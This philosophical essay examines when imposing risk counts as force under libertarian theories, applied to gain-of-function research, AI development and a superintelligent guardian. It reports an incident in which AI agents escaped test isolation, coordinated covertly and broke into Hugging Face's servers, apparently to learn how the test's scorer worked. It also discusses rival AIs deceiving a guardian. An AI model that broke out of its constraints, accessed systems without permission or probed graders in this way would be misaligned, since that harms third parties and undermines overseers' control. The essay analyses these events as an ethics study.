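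One weakness of this test is that it requires compensation for the risk but not for the harm. If the virus escapes and kills 40 million people, the fact that each had slightly better prospects beforehand does little to justify the deaths to their families. Another weakness is that a person's refusal makes no difference under the test. In Lercher's example, a doctor who injects an unconscious Christian Scientist violates her rights even if the drug is good for her. A man might likewise say that he would rather face natural flu than a smaller total risk that includes a man-made virus.

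One can reply that the doctor could leave his patient alone, but a laboratory can't exempt one man from a pandemic. If one man's refusal is binding, he can stop the research for everybody, including people who would die without it. Nobody can ask 8 billion people for consent, and Nozick was willing to consider boundary crossings without consent in such cases if the benefits were great. But a laboratory can't be relied on to judge whether the benefits of its own research are great enough.

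Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, want to extend two requirements of the Nuremberg Code to research that endangers the public. Judges drew up the Code for experiments on human subjects after the Nazi doctors' trial. Under these requirements, an experiment must promise benefits that no other method could produce, and the risk must be in proportion to those benefits. This would rule out much unnecessary danger. But the Code's first requirement is the voluntary consent of the subject, which this research can't obtain from everyone it endangers. The other two requirements help determine when a risk is worth taking, but they don't establish that anyone is entitled to impose it without consent.

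Selgelid offers democracy as a substitute for individual consent. He thinks decisions about the research should reflect, as far as possible, the public's values and attitude to risk, and should involve other countries because a pandemic would reach them too. He quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who calls it unethical to endanger so many members of the public and consult only scientists. This is sensible advice for a government, but a Dutch vote can't give consent for a farmer in Laos, and even a world vote would leave a minority exposed against its will. Selgelid also places studies on a spectrum from acceptable to unacceptable, without a sharp line between them, so a guardian with the power to close a laboratory would still have to decide at which point on the spectrum to do it.

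### Where governments draw the line

The United States has recently become much stricter about gain-of-function research. On 5 May 2025, the day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready.

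The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". If it is unclear whether a project meets this definition, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

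The officials who wrote this policy, like the guardian's builders, had to decide which chances were small enough to ignore. They relied on expert judgement rather than a number. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This de minimis threshold applies to the chance that an experiment will produce a dangerous agent, not to any person's chance of dying from it.

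The policy also departs from the further-decision principle. Its list of harmful consequences can include an "information hazard", so the danger that somebody will misuse a result can count against the experiment. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals are involved. According to a footnote, the contribution of some research to vaccines and other countermeasures should also be weighed against the possible harm.

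Critics think the wording leaves too much open. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts warn the restrictions could leave the United States less prepared for future outbreaks.

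These rules mostly determine what the government will pay for. An institution that breaks them can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. But a company that does the same experiment and takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The policy states that stopping all such research would require further legislation. A privately funded virus is just as dangerous to the neighbours, so this distinction reflects the government's powers and not anybody's rights. A guardian would have no grants to withhold, and would have to treat both laboratories alike.

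## Would building a dangerous AI system count as force?

Companies build the most advanced AI systems mostly with private money, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants. To stop such a company, a guardian would need a reason that applies to people running their own computers on their own premises. Nozick and most of the people who argued with him never considered this case, so we can only infer what their theories imply about it.

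Building an AI system also involves several acts. A company may discover a better training method and publish it. It may then train a system by running an enormous computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. It may use the system internally, sell customers access to it over the internet, or release the weights so anyone can run a copy.

### From research to release

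Nozick's further-decision principle distinguishes dangerous AI systems by whether someone must still decide to do wrong before harm occurs. A system that might do harm on its own resembles the device with the countdown, because once the company has switched it on and connected it to the outside world, harm can follow without any such decision. A system that is dangerous only because a customer might use it to build a weapon is more like an army, since somebody still has to decide to attack.

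The principle probably protects a researcher who only publishes a training method, because other people would have to decide to build something dangerous with it. Training a system is harder to judge, because a finished system does nothing until someone runs it, but companies train systems in order to run them. If a company knows that running its system would be reckless, training it is a step in a plan to do wrong, and the weakest version of the principle lets a guardian stop it. If the company sincerely and reasonably believes that the system is safe, training it is a dangerous act that may lead to deaths without any further wrong decision. The same version lets a guardian forbid that training too if the danger is great enough. Among developers who train dangerous systems, one who has no plan to run the system has the best claim to protection.

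When the danger is misuse, the principle restricts releasing a system's weights less than selling access to it. Releasing the weights is like publishing the plans of a bank's alarm. A company that sells access runs the system on its own computers for each customer, so it is more like a locksmith who unknowingly opens a house for a burglar. The locksmith may be innocent, but he was there and could have asked whose house it was. Yet releasing the weights is arguably more dangerous, because a company can cut off a customer but can't recall the copies. A guardian that followed the principle would therefore have more power over the sale of access, even though misuse is easier to control there.

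### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

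Hugging Face owned the servers and had not agreed to let the agents in, so this was a boundary crossing, much as if OpenAI's employees had picked the lock of Hugging Face's office. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A guardian that left developers alone until they put a system on the market would have had no reason to examine it.

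California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

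The state argues that OpenAI's practices could put the public and critical infrastructure at risk, which would make the company a public nuisance. The nuisance claim lets the state object to a continuing danger without showing that each risky test was an act of force. A guardian with a mandate only against force and fraud would lack that option. Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. That goes further than full compensation, which would let the company keep its gains.

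Under the weakest version of Nozick's principle, a guardian could have stopped the test before it began if an escape was likely enough. Under Rothbard's rule, it would have had to wait until the agents started to break in. According to the complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, so a guardian that waited could still have cut it short. Waiting would have been much riskier if the agents could have done lasting damage within minutes.

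### Whose decision was it?

OpenAI did not order its agents to attack anyone. If a company's employees had done the same thing against instructions, most people would blame the employees first. Similarly, the law often does not hold people responsible for merely making harm possible when someone else freely and knowingly chose to do it. So a developer might argue that it is not responsible for the break-in, because the agents' decision came between the test and it.

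Some evidence suggests that the agents made decisions. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A forum post of the same findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, mentions one that declined because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious.

On the other hand, many of the agents were copies of the same models in similar situations, and nearly 60% of those on the message board joined in. A developer can run a model thousands of times before using it and count how often it misbehaves. The agents may still have made choices, since statisticians can predict roughly how many burglaries a city will have even though burglars choose to commit them. But unlike the statisticians, the developer produced the tendencies it can measure, by training the agents, and could have trained them differently.

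If an AI's own decision counted as a further decision to do wrong, Nozick's principle would have the odd result of protecting developers who made their systems more like people. A guardian could stop a company from building a crude machine that might kill people through a malfunction, but would have to let the company build a sophisticated one that might choose to kill them.

In Katz's example, Dr Yu takes a herb that makes him want to kill. If someone deliberately brings about a state of mind that leads to a killing, the decision to kill seems too closely tied to his earlier act to excuse him. The same reasoning might apply to a developer who shapes an AI system's mind. The developer can inspect the system's behaviour in advance, choose to deploy a thousand copies and switch them off, at least until the system escapes. Parents also shape their children's minds, but they don't have these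 kinds of control, and we don't arrest a mother when her grown son robs a bank.

Nozick's remarks about responsibility support the same conclusion. He denies that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among wrongdoers, so the agents' guilt, if they have any, need not reduce the developer's. But he was discussing a man who persuades others to do wrong. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so its fault is probably closer to negligence.

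A guardian could stop an attack in progress without settling this. Nozick allows force even against an innocent man falling down a well towards you, so the guardian could shut down the agents whether or not they are responsible. Responsibility matters more when the guardian wants to punish the developer, or to stop him before any attack begins.

### How large is the risk?

The break-in damaged a company, but people worry much more about systems that could kill millions or cause human extinction. Under nearly every theory of risk, a guardian would need to know how likely that is. There are no past cases to count, so researchers ask experts for estimates.

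The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at prediction. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and remained a capable assistant, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly and could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

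In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before, and a 12% chance if they took practical and cost-effective precautions.

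These figures are much higher than the forecasters', partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is much lower. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy as a catastrophe. Their 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows the uncertainty about the panel's average and is a poor guide to how much individual experts disagreed.

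Other surveys show wide disagreement. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. People who think the risk is negligible rarely go to such meetings. In a much broader survey in 2023, AI researchers answered a similar question without a deadline. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

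One reader of the safety leaders' survey pointed to an older forecasting tournament. Even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of its estimates for extinction by AI this century ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

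AI systems might estimate the risk better than people do, which matters because a guardian would itself be an AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how language models answered the question from the 2023 survey. But these models learn largely from what people have written, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

Rothbard's complaint that nobody can measure most risks is therefore stronger for AI than for driving. But not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to treat it as zero. A man who doesn't know how many of a revolver's hundred chambers are loaded still isn't allowed to point it at his housemate and pull the trigger.

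### A revolver with a hundred chambers

Switching on a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone is like pointing a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers at all 8 billion people at once. The expected death toll is 80 million. Each person's risk is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold that some regulators use, so a guardian that counted any imposed risk as force would almost certainly have to count this one.

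If the chance is one in a billion, each person's risk is only a thousandth of that threshold. A guardian that relied on the threshold would conclude that the developer had used force on nobody, even though the expected number of deaths is eight. The same guardian would stop a man on his way to kill eight strangers. The comparison isn't exact, because the developer will almost certainly kill nobody.

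The surveys concern what all developers and users do over many decades, while a guardian would have to judge what one company is doing now. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow. Since the catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, each person's average risk of dying in it is at least 0.2%. Dividing that risk evenly among ten developers over 74 years gives about 2.7 in a million per developer per year. The 10% estimate for rapid progress gives about 13.5 in a million.

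Both figures exceed a threshold of one in a million a year, but only the second exceeds one in 100,000. Dividing the risk evenly is artificial, because the danger would probably be concentrated in a few companies and years, and some of it comes from people who misuse AI. But the example shows that whether a company counts as an aggressor could depend on how fast the whole field is moving, which no single company controls.

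One could instead judge the developer by his own estimate of the risk, since a man who believes there is a bullet in the gun is more blameworthy than one who sincerely thinks it is empty. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom from AI below 0.01%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. But Amodei was estimating the danger from AI in general, and he may believe that his own company reduces it.

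A guardian that used developers' own estimates would also reward those who avoided thinking about the danger or lied about it. The people exposed face the same risk whatever the developer believes. His beliefs matter for punishment, but they are a poor guide to whether someone should stop him.

### Nobody left to pay

Compensation would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. At $10 million per death, 8 billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times what the world produces in a year.

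Nozick's suggestion that people could sell the right to a payout on their death doesn't help, because nobody would pay for the right to collect money after everyone, including the buyer, had died.

That leaves paying people in advance for the risk. At a 1% chance of extinction, the developer would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion altogether, which no developer could pay. At one in a billion, he would owe each person one cent, or $80 million altogether. A large AI company could easily afford that if it could send the payments cheaply, but some people would refuse at any price.

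These sums all leave out the people who would never be born, whom many writers on extinction regard as the greatest loss. A theory like Nozick's has trouble counting them because nobody can cross the boundary of a person who never exists.

#### Charging for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to make developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes requiring developers to carry insurance and holding them strictly liable for harm from advanced AI systems, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. When an accident is small enough for the developer to pay for but could easily have been much worse, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked.

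Let L be the loss in a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, q its probability, and s the probability of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If the court adds q × L / s to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected extra payment equals the expected loss from the disaster. Suppose the disaster has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening and would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million. If the smaller accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the extra damages are $1 billion, which a large company could pay.

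The Hugging Face break-in looks like a good candidate, because the harm was limited and a similar escape by a more capable system might be much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that smaller accidents are much more likely than the worst disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

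But this method fails when the damages are more than any company could pay. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow. At $10 million a death, 800 million deaths would cost $8 quadrillion, so a 1% chance of that has an expected cost of $80 trillion. Dividing by 0.62 gives extra damages of about $129 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The threat of such damages would deter a company no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

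Compulsory insurance would help with risks that insurers can cover, because an insurer would demand precautions before agreeing to cover them. For larger risks, the insurer would have to set a premium while expert estimates of the risk differed by a factor of thousands, and it couldn't pay the claim anyway. If no insurer would sell the policy, requiring one would amount to a ban.

For a believer in rights, Weil's proposal also pays the wrong people. If Hugging Face received $1 billion because OpenAI's tests had endangered everybody, a farmer in Laos would have borne part of the risk and received nothing. Who gets the money matters little for Weil's goal of making developers take more care, but it matters a good deal if the payment is supposed to make a crossing permissible.

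#### What would people owe a developer they stopped?

Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who stopped a large AI company would probably owe it as little as they would owe the virologists. The company could still sell safer systems, and its engineers could find other well-paid work. Its investors might lose billions, but that alone isn't a disadvantage in Nozick's sense.

A wider ban would require much more compensation. If a guardian thought that people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers and took those computers away, it would disadvantage almost everybody, as a ban on driving would. Those who wanted the ban would have to compensate billions of people, most of whom would also be the ones supposed to pay. So the principle does little to protect a few large companies, but it gives everyone else some protection against a ban on their home computers.

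### Rights on both sides

Libertarians who oppose restrictions can argue from property rights. A developer owns his computers, buys his electricity and hires people who want to work for him. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, treats government limits on owning and using computing resources for lawful purposes as a threat to the rights of property and free expression. The state must show that any such limit is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This creates a strong but not absolute presumption in the developer's favour, and preventing a large number of deaths seems about as compelling an interest as a state could have.

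The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. Thierer relies mainly on the benefits of innovation, but a believer in rights could defend a similar rule as a way to avoid the paralysis problem. But the rule works best when people can correct a mistake after seeing the harm, which would be impossible if the mistake caused extinction.

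Rothbard's theory protects the developer more. A developer who trains a system on his own machines has not begun an overt act of invasion, and estimates ranging from one in a million to 37% don't prove anything beyond a reasonable doubt. Warren's account probably leads to a similar answer, because few people would ordinarily call training an AI model an aggressive action. These are inferences, but they follow closely from what each writer says about risk. Under both theories, a guardian could respond once a system attacked, which may be too late if the system can outwit or outrun whoever is trying to stop it.

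The libertarian case for stopping a developer starts from the same rights. Owning a computer doesn't entitle a developer to risk his neighbours' lives, just as owning a revolver doesn't. The neighbours haven't consented, and most of them impose no comparable risk on him, so the danger is not reciprocal in Fletcher's sense. Saeri and colleagues found much the same imbalance when their experts rated developers of general-purpose AI among those most responsible for dealing with the risks, and AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to them. A developer would also die in an extinction, but sharing the risk doesn't remove the need for other people's consent.

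Huemer's theory seems to give the strongest reason to intervene of the libertarian theories of risk, because under it every risk counts, however small. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people weighs as much as 80 million certain killings, which far outweighs one company's freedom to use its computers. Even a one-in-a-billion chance weighs as much as eight certain killings. But a guardian that reasoned this way would also have to weigh the lives a new system might save.

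Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a non-libertarian, rights-based argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They claim that the right to life in international law obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens human survival. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm may be irreversible.

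Nozick's negative rights don't include a right to protection by the state, so he would probably reject this duty. The argument also doesn't settle whether a developer has violated anybody's rights, because a state might have the same duty to protect people from an asteroid. It is a better reason to give a guardian wider powers than to call the developer an aggressor.

### If somebody else would build it anyway

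A developer may accept that his system is dangerous and reply that a rival will build one if he doesn't. This reply has some merit. Saeri and colleagues note that a company that slows down for safety bears the whole burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

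Suppose a careless rival is about to build a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a more careful developer could build one with a 1% chance. If the first system makes the second unnecessary, the careful developer halves the danger by finishing first. If both companies build their systems, he raises it from 2% to nearly 3%. His excuse for building depends on which of these is true, and each developer has an interest in believing the first.

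If this is true, everybody is better off than if the careful developer had done nothing, so in a sense he has fully compensated them in advance. But Nozick doesn't accept full compensation as a general licence to cross boundaries, and he thinks a side constraint applies even when breaking it would reduce the total number of violations. On this view, a man may not play Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate with a hundred-chamber revolver, even if someone else would otherwise use one with fifty chambers. Some people will find that too strict, since the housemate would presumably prefer the hundred chambers, though it would be much better if somebody took away both guns.

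A guardian would have little reason to accept a developer's excuse that someone else would build the system anyway. That excuse is strongest when no one can restrain all the developers, but a guardian able to stop one developer can stop his rivals too.

### Catastrophic moral horror

If building a dangerous system already counts as force, a guardian that stops the developer is defending his victims. Otherwise, destroying his computers violates his rights, and the guardian would need an exception to the rule against such violations.

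In a footnote to his discussion of side constraints, Nozick asks whether they are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Human extinction would surely qualify. A follower of Nozick could therefore let a guardian stop a developer who was certain to cause it, without deciding whether training an AI system crosses anyone's boundary.

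The exception is hard to apply because nobody is certain that a dangerous AI system would cause a catastrophe. If a 1% chance of extinction is enough, we need a reason why 0.12% isn't, and Nozick gives no more help here than he did with ordinary risks. If any chance is enough, the guardian is allowed to violate rights whenever it can imagine a path to disaster. If the catastrophe has to be imminent, as in the stricter theory Warren describes, the guardian might have to wait until the system is already out of control.

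A developer could also claim the exception. If he believes that only his system can prevent a war or a plague, he may say this entitles him to endanger everyone without asking. His claim has the same form as the guardian's, and both depend on estimates that other people have good reason to doubt.

The exception is also less restrained than self-defence, at least until someone specifies its limits. A defender may use force only against the person or thing that threatens him, and only as much as he needs. But the easiest way to avoid a horror might be to violate the rights of people who threaten nobody. For example, the quickest way to shut down a data centre might be to cut the power to a whole city, which would probably kill some hospital patients. Those patients have imposed no risk on anyone, and Nozick doesn't say whether avoiding a horror would permit killing them.

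## How does the answer change when the enforcer is a superintelligence?

Nozick's enforcers are people, who know little more than those they restrain and can seldom be there in time to intervene. A superintelligent guardian would foresee more and act faster, so it could enforce the rules without some of the bans he defended. But it would also have powers that no protection agency has ever had, and its builders would endanger everyone by switching it on.

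### The light switch

A man comes home at nine every evening and turns on his hall light. One night, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) thinks the man infringed his neighbour's right not to be harmed, though he was not at fault. In her view, what a person ought to do depends on the facts, not on what he knows. She imagines bystanders who can see what is about to happen. She thinks it would be weird for them to tell the man that they know something he doesn't, and that turning on the light will violate his neighbour's rights if they reveal it but not if they keep quiet.

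A guardian would often be in the bystanders' position. If the facts determine whether the man may touch the switch, the guardian's forecast matters more than his own because it is a better guide to the facts.

Thomson applies the same reasoning to a case where the flash misses the neighbour. If the coincidences were already in place, the man imposed a high risk and acted wrongly, however innocent he was. But she doesn't think we need a right against risk to explain this. She says playing Russian roulette on somebody is wrong because it imposes a high risk on him and nothing justifies it. A guardian that enforced only rights could not forbid an act on those grounds.

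She also doubts that most risks have a definite size. If a landowner throws a log onto a highway, a man who walks there every morning might trip over it and get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. Somebody now in Hong Kong might change his plans, fly in and trip over it too. A guardian could deal with much of this by estimating the chance of each injury to each person, but it would still have to decide which chances were small enough to ignore.

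The legal scholar John Oberdiek rejects Thomson's view in *Imposing Risk* (2017). According to Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, Oberdiek doesn't think the agent's own belief can determine how risky an act is either, because that would excuse someone who ignored clear evidence of danger. Statistics alone can't determine it, because a man's chance of dying in a car crash may change depending on whether we describe him as an American male, a native of Indiana or a smoker. Oberdiek asks what a reasonable person would have found out before acting. Moral rules are supposed to guide people, so they can't require knowledge people have no way to get.

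This is a good reason not to blame the man at the light switch, but a rule for the guardian should take account of what the guardian can know. It therefore seems sensible to judge whether the man deserves punishment by his own evidence, and whether to stop him by the guardian's forecast. Nozick's theory is compatible with this division, since he allows defensive force against people who are not to blame. Often the guardian would only have to tell the man what the switch will do. On both Thomson's view and Oberdiek's, he ought to leave it alone once he knows.

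A warning works less well if nobody can check it. Suppose the guardian puts the chance that a chemist's experiment will kill his neighbours at one in ten, while the best human chemists put it at one in a million, and the guardian's reasoning is too long for anyone to follow. People could try to judge the guardian by its record. If its forecasts were accurate and it allowed 1,000 acts that it rated at one in ten, about 100 should cause harm. But it would presumably stop most such acts, and testing its one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of cases. Nozick let a protection agency stop a method of justice if the agency had too little information about it. The chemist could likewise object that he has too little information about how the guardian made its forecast.

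#### If the guardian knew everything

Nozick says his case for banning unreliable methods of justice rests on people's ignorance. He asks whether anyone could claim a right to stop another person from punishing the guilty if everyone knew all the facts. He doesn't answer, but he notes that people who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about which acts deserve punishment and how severe the punishment should be.

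The same question arises about his ban on driving with epilepsy, which he thought people could impose because they can't tell which drivers will have a seizure at the wheel. Suppose a country bans 1,000 such drivers and pays each $3,500 a year to compensate for the disadvantage, or $3.5 million in total. If a guardian could narrow the dangerous drivers down to 20, the ban would cost $70,000 a year and the other 980 could drive. A guardian with perfect foresight would only have to keep each driver off the road on the day of his seizure.

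In the case of the sleeping housemate, a guardian that knew the chamber was empty would know that pulling the trigger could not hurt her. On a purely factual view, it would have no reason to interfere. McCarthy, however, assumes that an act's expected consequences, not its actual ones, decide whether it is permissible, so two equally risky acts are equally wrong even if only one causes harm. The risk then depends on whose evidence we use. Given what the gunman knew, he imposed a one-in-six chance of death, but given what the guardian knew, he imposed none. The guardian might reasonably let him pull the trigger and penalise him afterwards, though a mandate limited to stopping force may not cover a penalty for an act it knew was harmless.

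### Stopping the car at the last moment

A police officer who sees a drunk start his car has to act at once, because she may not get another chance. A guardian that controlled every car's brakes could wait until somebody was in danger. McCarthy allows defensive force only when it is necessary. If the guardian can safely wait, forcing the drunk out of his car at the start is not necessary. So a more capable guardian may have less right to use force early.

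How long the guardian can wait before intervening depends partly on physics. At 90 miles an hour, a car's braking distance is about 125 metres. If a child steps out from behind a hedge 50 metres ahead, even instant braking leaves the car travelling at about 70 miles an hour when it reaches her. The guardian must therefore brake before she steps out, so it has to predict what she will do or slow the car whenever a child is near the road. Waiting can also be worse for the driver, because an emergency stop might injure him, while a limit on the car's speed would only annoy him.

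Suppose that without a guardian, a reckless drive has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody, and that the guardian fails in one emergency out of 10,000. With the guardian, the chance of a death is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, a little less than the risk of an ordinary ten-mile trip in America today. If careful driving is acceptable at that level of risk, it is hard to see why reckless driving under the guardian's protection should count as force. Fletcher could answer that the reckless driver still endangers careful drivers much more than they endanger him, because the guardian also reduces the risk they pose.

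Oberdiek's theory of pure risk seems to support the more lenient answer. As Simons describes it, a drunk driver wrongs even the people he misses, because he takes away options such as crossing the road safely. Oberdiek compares this to setting a trap that leaves a person unable to step in a certain place. If the guardian will certainly stop the car, a pedestrian can still cross safely and has not lost that option. Applying the theory this way is an inference, since Oberdiek was not writing about guardians.

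Simons doubts that lost options explain what is wrong with risk. In his example, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but nothing the patient chooses to do will make this more likely. He has the same options as before, yet the surgeon has plainly done something terrible to him. The objection is convincing, but it doesn't show that a reckless driver wrongs anybody when a guardian is ready to stop him, because the pedestrian, unlike the patient, is hardly in danger.

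#### When there is no later chance

A virus is harder to stop than a car. If the number of infected people doubles every four days, one infected laboratory worker leads to about 1,000 cases in forty days and a million in eighty. A guardian might notice the first infection within hours, but it might miss a worker who had no symptoms and had already boarded a plane.

Waiting would also shift the burden to other people. If the guardian let a laboratory keep working until something escaped, it might then have to confine hundreds of passengers who never chose to put anyone at risk. Closing the laboratory earlier would burden only the virologists and the people their research might have helped. The rule that force must be necessary therefore doesn't always favour waiting, because the guardian has to consider whom it will need to use force against later.

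A rival superintelligence could also make the guardian less reliable. A speeding car doesn't make the guardian any worse at stopping cars, so the guardian's failure rate stays at one in 10,000. A rival able to deceive or overpower the guardian might raise that rate to one in two, both for the rival's own attacks and for every other danger the guardian was holding back. People could then no longer justify a reckless act by pointing out that the guardian would catch it in time.

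### Rivals

For this reason, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes other superintelligences as the biggest threat to the night watchman's ability to keep the peace. The night watchman would stop any training run that might produce a comparable system, or inspect the new system to make sure it wouldn't do anything the night watchman would want to prevent. It would also keep improving itself so it could safely allow other AI systems to become more capable.

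In Nozick's account, the dominant protection agency may not forbid people to join or set up a rival. He compares it to a restaurant, which is entitled to serve and bill people who choose to eat there but has no right to their custom. Similarly, the agency may use the power its clients have given it, but it isn't entitled to be the one they give it to. By the same reasoning, a guardian couldn't ban a rival merely to remain dominant.

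Nozick would make the first agency wait until a growing rival does something wrong, even though the agency may by then be too weak to resist it. He would also make a country wait if its neighbour were merely arming.

This reply doesn't fully meet the objection. In the objection, the first agency may end up *unable* to enforce anyone's rights, but Nozick accepts only that waiting will leave it in a "less strong position." The difference may not matter much for human agencies, since a weakened agency can find allies and rebuild. But if a guardian loses to a rival superintelligence, it and the people it was protecting may never get another chance.

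The further-decision principle doesn't protect the builders of a rival AI that might attack without any human deciding that it should, so the guardian could stop them if an attack was likely enough. But this reasoning applies to dangerous AI systems in general, including ones too weak to challenge the guardian, and doesn't justify stopping a rival that is very likely to behave well.

The hardest case is a system that works perfectly and does what its builders want. Suppose a peaceful country is building one because it doesn't want to depend on somebody else's guardian. Its leaders might one day order an attack, but they have not decided to, and self-defence is Nozick's example of a legitimate reason for joining another agency. On his principle, the guardian would have to let the country finish the system. Most people who wanted a guardian would probably find this unacceptable, because peace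 would last only as long as those leaders and their successors chose to keep it. They could defend a ban by arguing that the danger was catastrophic, but the ban would be an exception to Nozick's principle.

Inspection restricts people less than a ban, but the night watchman would be judging its own competitor. Suppose the night watchman has a subtle flaw that makes it treat some peaceful protests as force. A better system would allow these protests, and might fail the inspection for that reason. The proposal includes a procedure for changing the night watchman's duties or retiring it, but this would require a consensus of the major powers, so a single power that benefited from the flaw could block its correction.

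The same author also suggests having two night watchmen, a Chinese one to oversee the United States and its allies and an American one to oversee everybody else. If this arrangement could keep the peace, equal strength alone would not make a second superintelligence intolerable. But the author doesn't say how the two systems would settle a disagreement, for example if the American one tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop it from intervening.

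### Watching everyone

A guardian can stop a car at the last moment or find a secret training run only if it is already watching. The best-known case for watching everybody is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and international cooperation improve greatly. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries.

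Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The figure is a guess, but Bostrom argues that even halving it might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, and if one person could destroy everything with it, it would make little difference whether 4,000 or 8,000 people wanted to.

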